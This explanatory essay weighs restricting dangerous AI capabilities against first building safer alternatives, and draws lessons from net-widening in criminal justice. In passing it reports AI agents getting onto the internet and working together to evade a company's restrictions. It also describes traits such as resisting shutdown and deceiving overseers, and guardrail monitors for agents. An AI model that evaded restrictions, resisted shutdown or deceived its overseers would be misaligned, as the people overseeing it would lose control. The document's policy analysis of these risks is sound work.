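# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities before or after safer alternatives exist

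## What does it mean to choose an order between restriction and replacement?

When a technology turns out to be dangerous, governments and companies usually have to limit access to it and give people another way to get what they used it for. They rarely finish both jobs at the same time, so someone has to decide which comes first. This question is familiar in sentencing, drug policy and energy. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the officials who oversee them now face it too, whenever a model has abilities that could do serious harm.

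A case from 2026 illustrates most parts of this choice. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that was 27 years old. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so the model is useful both to people who maintain software and to people who attack it. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start repairing their systems.

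Nine weeks later the company released a guarded version, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. When separate AI systems called classifiers flag a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model among the subjects the classifiers cover. Anthropic said this affected under 5 percent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. The selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this division in November 2026, when its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply for it.

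### The basic terms

A restriction is any measure that reduces access to a capability, from a usage limit to a ban. Withholding restricts a capability that exists but that its developer has not released, as Anthropic did in April. Withdrawal restricts a capability that people already use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the release, that barred foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the situation a fragile truce. People notice a withdrawal because they lose a tool they may have built their work around, whereas people who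 would have benefited from a withheld capability may never learn what they missed.

A safer alternative is a system or practice meant to meet the same need with less risk. Fable 5 was one for most users of the flaw-finding model. A fallback is whatever users turn to when an option disappears, whether it is safer or more dangerous. Anthropic also uses "fallback" to describe Opus 4.8 taking over a flagged request. If the user accepts that answer, Opus 4.8 is the fallback in the general sense too. But a security researcher who finds the answer too weak may try a rival company's model, go back to older scanning tools, or give up. A developer can decide which alternative to offer but has much less control over which fallback users choose.

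How far a restriction reaches depends on how people get the model. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor use and end access. Fable is hosted, and the June shutdown took effect for every user at once. According to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards.

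### The possible orders

Restriction-first means limiting the risky option before a safer alternative is ready. The main worry is substitution, in which users move from the restricted option to a fallback that may be worse. For example, if a company shuts down a monitored model, some of its users may switch to an unmonitored one.

Replacement-first means building and deploying the safer alternative before limiting the risky option. The main worry is net-widening, in which people use the alternative in addition to what it was supposed to replace, so the whole system grows. A court with a new community sentence may give it to people who would otherwise have gone home, and still send as many people to prison as before.

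In a linked sequence, the restriction takes effect by a deadline or on a condition tied to the readiness of the alternative. A government might fix a date for closing its coal plants and allow a delay only if new generating capacity misses an agreed target. When a capability is withheld, the restriction is already in force, and the condition determines when it ends. Anthropic's April announcement partly fit this pattern. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. The company set no deadline, and it would judge for itself whether it was ready.

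The remaining arrangement is a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before everyone does. *Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a range of access policies for AI with cybersecurity skills, from wide promotion of lower-risk capabilities to denial by default for the most dangerous, and recommends favouring defenders across that range. Such a window can be part of any of the other orders. Project Glasswing was restriction-first for the general public for nine weeks, while its partners had early access and used that time to repair software, which leaves attackers with less to find once similar models spread.

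### Steering the order in which technologies arrive

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters, and that people can influence it, is older than any of these models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and where the technology needs no rare materials or large plants. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all those that protect against the dangers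 of others, and called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons.

The same paper also makes a stark case for restriction, although people often read the preceding argument as one for replacement-first. Bostrom imagined a leading laboratory that has just built a general-purpose molecular assembler, when dangerous replicators are much easier to make than any defence against them and other laboratories are close behind. He argued that states should then limit the uses of assemblers and monitor compliance until countermeasures are in place, using force if a country refuses to join. This is a linked sequence, because the limit would last only until the defence was ready. The two recommendations are consistent, because which one applies depends on whether the defence would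 arrive in time if nobody held the danger back.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, applied the idea to mainstream innovation policy. They modeled it on climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies early reduces the harm from fossil fuels. They proposed considering a whole portfolio of technologies, delaying or halting those that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. They presented this as one approach among several, not a substitute for wider governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* by Sandbrink et al. (2024), keeps the argument under a new name.

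The authors divide risk-reducing technologies into three kinds, which one of them explains with examples in a separate chapter, Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture on a fossil-fuel power plant is one, and so are the coded locks that reduce the chance of someone misusing a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, which Sandberg treats as a clear case of good ordering, fits here.
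- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it takes the place of coal.

In the case of the flaw-finding model, the classifiers are a safety technology, the repaired software is a defence, and Opus 4.8 is a partial substitute. The type of alternative affects what can go wrong with an order. A substitute fails if too few users switch to it from the risky option. A defence can work even if none of them switch, but it has to be in place before attackers are ready.

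Steering of this kind requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg's historical survey suggests that foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the destructive power of nuclear weapons, and harder for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to copy and in demand, as the US government found when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. By these criteria, a hosted model is fairly easy to restrict and an open-weight model very hard. The question of order barely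 arose for human reproductive cloning, another of Sandberg's cases. Most countries banned it, and the bans appear to have held because hardly anyone wanted it.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raised two objections to Bostrom's version. The first is that it gives up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. The second is that people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. For example, many analysts thought the missile shield the United States planned in the 1980s would make a first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few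 people would now list it, though he finds it plausible that the protective work will need superintelligence.

The second objection is more serious for AI. A model that finds software flaws can be used for attack or defense, depending on who has it and when, so it can't be classified as a good or bad technology. Anthropic responded by classifying the users instead.

### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows when each order reduces harm. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented.

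Under a replacement-first order, the alternative is available for a time before anyone limits the risky option. If one use of the risky option causes harm *r* and one use of the alternative causes a smaller harm *a*, then *A* uses of the alternative change total harm by *A* × (*a* − *d* × *r*), where the displacement ratio *d* is the number of risky uses that each use of the alternative replaces. Total harm therefore falls only if *d* is greater than *a*/*r*. With *r* at 1 and *a* at 0.2, the alternative has to replace more than one risky use for every five uses of its own.

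Suppose that restricting first removes *N* uses of the risky option, each of which causes harm *r*. If a share *s* of those uses moves to a fallback that causes harm *f* per use, total harm changes by *N* × (*s* × *f* − *r*), so it falls only if *s* is below *r* divided by *f*. If the fallback is twice as harmful as the risky option, the restriction reduces harm as long as fewer than half of the uses move there. If the fallback is no more harmful than the risky option, substitution can at most cancel the gain.

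| Order | Assumption | Harm added | Harm removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement-first, 60 uses of the alternative at harm 0.2 | Displacement ratio 0.25 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Replacement-first, 60 uses of the alternative at harm 0.2 | Displacement ratio 0.1 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Restriction-first, 100 uses at harm 1 removed, fallback at harm 2 | Share moving 0.3 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Restriction-first, 100 uses at harm 1 removed, fallback at harm 2 | Share moving 0.6 | 120 | 100 | +20 |

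The order matters because the two tests interact. In the last row, 60 of the 100 uses move to the fallback, and the net change in harm is +20. If the safer alternative is ready when the restriction arrives, and half of those 60 uses go to it instead, the new harm is 30 × 2 plus 30 × 0.2, or 66, and the net change is −34. In the third row, however, the restriction prevents 40 units of harm in every period it is in force, so each period spent waiting for the alternative allows 40 more units of harm.

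Lost benefits should also be counted. In the third row, 70 of the 100 uses stop. If the fallback serves its users as well as the original did, and each lost use was worth more than about 0.57 to the person concerned, in the same units as the harm, the lost benefits outweigh the harm avoided. The same reasoning can justify an alternative that fails the displacement test. At a ratio of 0.1, harm rises by 6, but there are 54 more uses than before, and if each is worth more than about 0.11, people are better off overall. That may well be true of a medical treatment, but it is hard to believe of a criminal sentence.

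This analysis uses average harm per use, which suits dangers that build up gradually. It is less suitable for the flaw-finding model, because one attacker may do more damage than thousands of ordinary users, and it fails in Bostrom's extreme case, where a single breach is enough to cause catastrophe. An average also leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, which matters most when a release is irreversible.

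## What order do the main proposals for AI recommend?

The main proposals for AI mostly concern a single, irreversible catastrophe, which the average harm per use leaves out. They recommend different orders, largely because their proponents disagree about whether a safer alternative exists or could exist in time.

### Halting without an alternative

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the purest restriction-first case. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reason roughly as follows:

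1. Companies are on course to build superintelligence, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system, so by default people lose control of it, and humanity probably dies out.
3. Learning to build one safely could take decades.
4. Stopping development takes technical, legal and institutional machinery, which governments have to build before they need it.

One proposal is for governments to build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. Controlling specialised chips would be one of the main ways to do this. Its proponents expect governments to use the Off Switch for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most capable AI that would last until researchers have good grounds to think work can resume without catastrophe.

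This argument does not depend on an alternative being ready. If the third premise is right, someone will build an unsafe design while a government is still waiting for a safe one. Barnett and Scher also doubt that a halt could be made unnecessary by defensive acceleration, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to invest heavily in technologies that favour defenders. They argue that some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

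They compare their plan with three alternatives and rate each on four dangers. One of these, lock-in, means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not a model.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
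| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states deter each other with threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The low ratings in the first row seem to apply to a Halt that countries have agreed to and can enforce. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving this as a separate drawback. They also concede that a Halt delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

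These concessions point to the plan's main weakness. A decades-long moratorium has to last through many changes of government, and everyone who wants what advanced AI could give them has a reason to break it, especially if the moratorium offers them nothing instead. Some critics of this approach, such as the policy researcher Helen Toner, would rather use the time before a capability spreads to adapt to it. Barnett and Scher can reply that the Off Switch is worth having even if nobody ever calls a Halt, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats.

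### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a restriction-first bill in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. They argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, that developers are already losing control of their systems and have not backed up their own promises to pause when safeguards fall behind. They conclude that Congress should stop the work now and let a regulator write the rules afterwards. In their main example, from July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

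The Act combines a permanent ban, a rule about dangerous traits and a temporary pause:

- **Superintelligence.** Nobody could ever develop or deploy it. The definition became narrower before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' later press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
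- **Precursor traits.** Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a detailed Spanish account of the bill, lists six: greatly speeding up AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure, resisting shutdown, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, improving itself autonomously, and deceiving people to escape oversight. A model with any of these would have to come off the internet, and its owner would have to disable it within 30 days unless the regulator could verify that the trait was gone.
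- **Advanced AI.** This means any model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that the government would adjust each year. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), except to remove a precursor trait or disable the model. Nor could anyone deploy an advanced model that was still unreleased.

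The Act does little to supply an alternative. Smaller models without the listed traits could continue, and after the pause companies could apply for permission to build larger ones. Neither the early summary nor the press release lists any money for building safer systems. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had approved safety rules. This resembles a linked sequence in that the pause ends when a condition is met, but the condition is that a regulator is ready, and a regulator can approve a safer system without being able to build one. The pause could also delay a safer alternative, because its exceptions cover repairs to existing models and a developer with a new, safer design would have to wait to train it at the restricted scale.

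Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the trait rule would outlaw systems already in use. The bill covers any model with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and its sponsors have said that current models can automate research and hack into computers. If Reason is right, much of the Act would withdraw existing models, and the users who lose them will look for replacements, possibly from foreign companies. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, would be a priority and might win some Republican votes, but he pointed back to the full Act for details of how that would work.

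A national ban is also hard to maintain if other countries keep building. The Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but President Donald Trump is opposed. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", though he did not seem to know the word's technical meaning. The bill has not passed, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

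### Barring one kind of AI and steering companies to another

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but his plan includes alternatives for developers to build. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and high autonomy, a combination he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He would have companies instead build AI tools that lack one of these properties, which can still be very useful. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it is fairly weak. A highly capable general system can be passive, answering questions and doing little on its own.

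*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, explains how the law could push companies towards safer systems. Developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and in some cases their executives would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would get a safe harbour, where the ordinary fault-based rules apply. Aguirre expects most companies to take the safe harbour. Legislators could clarify liability quickly, while licensing and safety standards would take longer to write.

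Aguirre would back this with a hard limit on computing power, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second when the model runs. He thinks governments could verify the limit through the few companies that make and operate the chips. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training, where the Sanders and Casar pause would begin, he asks only that developers report what they use. The restriction and the replacement would therefore take effect together, since developers could build tools from the first day and the limit would bind only those who tried to go far beyond them.

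The plan assumes that systems lacking one property can meet most of the demand for AGI, and that they will continue to lack it. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools, because a system that acts for itself saves its owner from reading and approving every suggestion. Passivity is also easy to remove. Anyone who can run a capable question-answering model can write a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer. The narrow tools are safer in this respect, since changing the software around a self-driving car does not turn it into a general planner, but they also meet less of the demand for AGI.

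Aguirre admits that the computing limit will get harder to maintain as chips improve, and that better algorithms may make it irrelevant or force governments to lower it. He presents the plan as a way to gain time. He would not wait to see whether a finished system is dangerous, because a developer who has spent huge sums on it will be under enormous pressure to use it.

### Scientist AI

The most developed design for a powerful but passive system comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to work on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes the design, called Scientist AI. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second component weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the evidence but disagree, the answer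 should reflect that uncertainty rather than express false confidence in one of them.

Developers first train ordinary AI models to imitate human text, then reward them for responses that people like or for completing tasks. Bengio and his colleagues worry that this teaches a model to pursue goals, including some that nobody intended, and to deceive people when deception helps it. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain, estimating whether a statement is true, mistaken or a lie. It would have no goals of its own and would take no actions.

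Scientist AI could help scientists form and test hypotheses, which would make it a substitute for agents. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents, a safety technology that lets people keep using them. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability were above a set limit.

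The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan for Scientist AI, so a government that counted on it as a replacement would be relying on unfinished research. In late 2026, the strongest models on the market still came from commercial labs, which sold them largely as agents. The unfinished state of the research matters more if Scientist AI is used as a guardrail. A guardrail has to keep up with the leading models, because one much weaker than the agent it checks will probably miss some of the dangers.

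A more basic difficulty is that the safer system may share most of its research with the dangerous one. An accurate model of the world is the hardest part of a capable agent to build. Someone who stole Scientist AI, or learned from its published methods, could make an agent by adding a goal and a loop that selects actions. A project meant to make agents unnecessary might then lead to more capable agents sooner. Secrecy and strong security would reduce this risk, but fewer outsiders could then check whether the system is as safe as its builders believe.

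### Speeding up the helpful capabilities

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closest to replacement-first. Its paper *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies Bostrom's idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive to individual AI capabilities. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above some amount of computing power. Forethought objects that this stops the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

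Forethought argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress may become so fast that a system people can easily control is soon followed by one they cannot. Governments would have little time to react, and a small lead could give one country or company power over everyone else. Forethought therefore wants the international project to have a monopoly only on large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Companies could do other advanced work, but they might need permission for each large run, or they might instead be liable to prosecution if a large model turned out to have the forbidden abilities. Forethought considers requiring permission more restrictive but less risky.

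Meanwhile, governments would pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching, and finding agreements that benefit every side. Governments could offer grants and prizes, build the systems themselves, or promise to buy access to a system once it reaches a set standard. Forethought hopes for superhuman ability in these narrow fields before more general or dangerous AI arrives. Most of these tools would help decision-makers handle the danger from a dangerous model rather than replace the model, so they are closer to what Sandbrink and colleagues call defensive technologies.

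This approach also gives companies and excluded countries less reason to resist. Companies could still profit from advanced AI, and the excluded countries would get many of its benefits without building a rival industry. Some tools are worth sharing even with an adversary. For example, a system that finds good treaties works better if both sides use it.

All of this depends on keeping the two sets of capabilities apart. Forethought acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model to do prohibited things, and that this problem might be too hard to solve. The capabilities are hardest to separate in AI research, which requires the same programming and reasoning that make a model useful elsewhere. Developers may also have built the restricted capability already. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified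 tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. A rule against automating AI research would now take a working tool away from companies, which is harder than stopping them from building it. Forethought accepts some extra danger in exchange for the helpful capabilities, but does not quantify the danger or the benefit.

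### Building the capacity to restrict later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend delaying the choice of order. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well. Their argument rests on four assumptions: AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what abilities it will have or how best to govern them; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

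In practice this means requiring developers to report on their models, having independent auditors check the reports, protecting whistleblowers, and paying for government testing. It also means writing rules that officials can update. To show why, Winter and Bullock cite California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, it would have been largely out of date within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also favor if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

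They oppose early restriction because governments have predicted technology badly and struggle to undo their own rules. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. They argue that a small chance of extinction doesn't justify a ban, because advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and authoritarian states would continue the research anyway.

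Unlike most of the others, their plan does not need a safer AI system, but it does need governments to still be able to impose restrictions when they want to. The fourth assumption makes this harder. If capacity takes years to build and AI improves faster than expected, the danger may arrive before the government has finished hiring. Winter and Bullock themselves say that releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning would probably not have been illegal. Reporting rules would have told officials about such a release but would not have stopped it. Keeping a government's options open can therefore conflict with keeping society's options open, because a government can easily tighten a permissive rule but cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released.

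Winter and Bullock reach a different conclusion from MIRI, but both want governments to have information and legal powers before an emergency. A government could build much of the Off Switch without deciding whether to call a Halt. The two sides disagree about how likely the government is to need the Off Switch, and about whether it will recognise that need in time.

### The factual questions that divide them

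Much of the dispute depends on timing. If a safe design is decades away and superintelligence is not, developing the replacement first leaves a long period of danger, and MIRI's order is hard to reject for anyone who accepts its other premises. If useful tools are only a year or two behind, a halt gives up a lot to avoid a short delay. METR's estimate shows that capabilities progress was speeding up in 2026, but not whether safety research was speeding up as much.

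The proposals from Aguirre, Bengio and Forethought all depend on developers being able to separate safe abilities from dangerous ones. Researchers can test this directly by giving a skilled team a realistic budget and a model that the rules would permit, then seeing whether the team can turn it into one that the rules would forbid. If the team usually succeeds, the permitted model is a weak form of the prohibited one, and the case for a general limit is stronger. The proposals from MIRI and the Act's sponsors don't depend on this separation, although they would give up more benefits if it turned out to be possible.

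Enforcing a restriction depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. The plans from MIRI, Aguirre and Forethought all rely on the fact that training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Cheaper training methods, of which DeepSeek's was an early sign, would weaken all three plans. A restriction might then delay the danger by only a few years, and safety would depend more on defences.

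Winter and Bullock's proposal depends on the danger becoming clear while a government can still act. The July incident at OpenAI is evidence for both sides. It was the kind of early, visible failure that an if-then rule needs as a trigger, and people regained control, but the company that ran the agents took nearly two weeks to find out.

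## Does a safer alternative replace the risky option or add to it?

Aguirre, Bengio and Forethought would all give people a safer option, but people may add it to what they already use. There are decades of data on this from criminal justice and energy. Governments introduced community sentences hoping to reduce their prison populations. Dams, nuclear plants and wind farms have grown alongside coal, oil and gas.

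### How an alternative to prison widens the net

In the 1960s, reformers in Britain and the United States began pressing governments to close prisons and reformatories and deal with offenders in the community, which they expected to be cheaper, kinder and at least as effective. In *The Punitive City*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1979) looked at the early results and concluded that the new programmes had mostly enlarged the system. In his fishing metaphor, the net widens when a programme draws in people the system would otherwise have left alone, and the mesh thins when people already in the system get more supervision than they would have had without the programme. Criminologists often call both effects net-widening.

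Suppose a court gets a new community sentence meant for people who would otherwise go to prison. A judge who thinks a burglar belongs in prison can still send him there. The judge may prefer to use the new sentence for someone at what Cohen calls the shallow end, a minor or first offender who would otherwise have got a fine, a discharge or ordinary probation. Judges who dislike both sending difficult children to a reformatory and releasing them with nothing done are especially keen on such programmes, and they send more people to the ones that look more helpful.

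The same thing happened with schemes that let the police refer young people to a programme instead of a court. Officers used to choose between letting a child go and starting a formal case, and they usually let the child go. The programme gave them a third option, which they used partly for children they would previously have released. Cohen cites a survey of eleven such projects in California, where only 51 percent of clients had really avoided the courts. The rest got more official attention than they would have without the project. An English study of community service orders likewise found that only half the offenders would otherwise have gone into custody.

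Some people then fail to complete the alternative. Cohen describes a community centre at Fort Des Moines where residents who did not keep up "a significant level of performance" went straight back to jail. Graebsch and Burkhardt point out in *Ambulant sanctions as an alternative to imprisonment in the European Union?* (2014) that when a court revokes a community sentence, the prison term comes on top of the part of that sentence already served. Someone who might once have paid a fine can therefore end up in prison for missing appointments.

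Suppose courts make 100 community orders, and 50 of them replace a prison sentence. If everyone completes their order, there are 50 fewer prison sentences. If 20 of the 100 people break the conditions and go to prison, the reduction falls to 30. If 50 do, there is no reduction, and the courts are also supervising another 50 people.

### Community sentences and prisons both grew in Europe

In *Have community sanctions and measures widened the net*, Aebi, Delgrande and Marguet (2015) examined whether community sentences replaced prison in 29 European countries from 1990 to 2010, using Council of Europe prison and probation statistics. The numbers of prisoners and of people serving community sentences both rose in almost every country, and crime trends could not explain the increase. By 2010, 17 of the 29 countries had more people on probation than in prison. If community sentences had been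 replacing prison, prison populations should have fallen as those sentences spread, at least where crime did not rise.

Spain had one of the steepest increases, from 8,143 community sentences in 2005 to more than 160,000 by 2013, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Community sentences won’t solve Europe’s prison problem*. Spain's prison population fell between 2010 and 2014, but by far too little for most of the new sentences to have replaced prison.

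Scotland is a more telling case because policymakers there explicitly aimed to divert people from prison. McNeill, Boone and Carr (2025), in *Probation and Parole in Europe*, report ten times as many community sentences per recorded crime in 2015 as in 1980. Fergus McNeill, a criminologist in Glasgow, told the website Prison Insider that the prison population kept rising over the same period while crime was stable or falling. He thinks policymakers' biggest mistake was designing new sentences without changing how judges chose between sentences. Judges often gave the new sentences to people they might previously have fined, and continued to use prison as before.

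Newer figures look similar. McNeill and his co-authors found in data for January 2023 that most countries with many people on probation also had moderate or high prison populations. In January 2025, the median country had 154 people on probation per 100,000 inhabitants, according to the Council of Europe's *Alternative sanctions to imprisonment grow moderately in Europe* (2026). The total number of people on probation grew by 2.7 percent in a year among services that reported both years, and almost half of Europe's prison systems were overcrowded or nearly full.

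### Would prisons have grown faster without the alternatives?

Defenders of community sentences can reply that these trends don't show what would have happened without such sentences. Politicians in many countries wanted tougher sentencing, and prison populations might have grown even faster if judges had had no alternative to prison.

To test whether community sentences have replaced prison, Aebi, Delgrande and Marguet add the number of people on probation to the number in prison. According to a summary by the Confederation of European Probation (CEP), the total is how many people should be in prison if every community sentence had replaced a prison sentence. In some countries the total is so high that they think nobody can deny that community sentences have widened the net, bringing in people who would not otherwise have gone to prison. Poland, for example, had 344 people on probation for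 every 100 in prison in 2025. If probation had only replaced prison, Poland without probation would have had more than four times as many prisoners.

That is hard to believe, but its implausibility only rules out full replacement. If a fifth of Poland's probationers would otherwise have been in prison, the prison population would have been about 70 percent larger without probation. Net-widening can therefore happen alongside a substantial reduction in imprisonment, and the English and Californian figures suggest it did. Whether the alternative is worthwhile overall depends on how much less harmful it is, as in the break-even calculation. McNeill and colleagues report that people who serve community sentences are reconvicted somewhat less often than those who serve short prison terms. That is a benefit for people diverted from prison, but it is little evidence of how a community sentence affects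 someone who would otherwise have paid a fine.

England and Wales offer a rough test of the reverse case, in which the alternative is used less. Community sentences there fell by more than 20,000 between 2010 and 2014. If these sentences had been holding prison numbers down, prison numbers should have risen. Across the eight jurisdictions that the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies and its partners examined, however, prison numbers tended to level off, and in some they fell. This evidence is weak because courts may have had fewer people to sentence.

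Some criminologists think the idea of net-widening rests on loose measurement. McMahon (1990), in *Net-Widening*, re-examined several key studies and found that they often reported only part of the trend in imprisonment and blurred basic differences between prison and probation data. McMahon also objected on political grounds that the literature had turned an older pessimism about reforming offenders into pessimism about reforming the justice system.

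Measurement problems remain. Some European agencies count people and others count orders, so one person can appear twice. Many totals include prisoners released early under supervision, who are on probation because they went to prison. Bulgaria introduced probation in 2005, with terms of three to five years, so its caseload was bound to climb at first as people joined and hardly anyone finished. Graebsch and Burkhardt consider it nearly impossible to prove a link between probation and prison numbers from such statistics, though they still think the research points to net-widening. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies adds that both numbers may respond to social and economic conditions unrelated to the choice of sentence.

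These criticisms weaken the case that community sentences *caused* the growth in punishment. But they give little support to the original promise that community sentences would reduce the use of prison, because prisons did not shrink in most of the countries that adopted such sentences.

### Where community sentences did replace prison

There are exceptions. Latvia was the only one of the eight jurisdictions where community sentences grew while the prison population fell over the whole period from 2000 to 2014, though its imprisonment rate was still among Europe's highest in 2014. In the 2023 data, Italy and Northern Ireland had relatively high probation rates and relatively low imprisonment rates. These cases don't show that the alternatives reduced imprisonment.

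A Swiss scheme provides better evidence about design. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database describes it as open only to people already given unsuspended prison sentences of up to 14 days. The correctional service then offered them unpaid work in places such as nursing homes and forests, with eight hours of work counting as one day in jail. Because the court had chosen prison before the work was offered, it could not give the work to people who would otherwise have paid a fine, which is the main way net-widening happens. The design does not remove net-widening completely, because a judge might still pass a short prison sentence more readily, knowing that the offender could work it off.

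Cohen mentions a blunter method, which is to close the institutions. He warned that alternatives would not guarantee a fall in imprisonment as long as the institutions stayed open, and named Massachusetts, which had closed its own, as the exception. Similarly, McNeill thinks that reducing Scotland's prison population today probably requires both fewer and shorter prison sentences.

### How much fossil fuel does clean energy displace?

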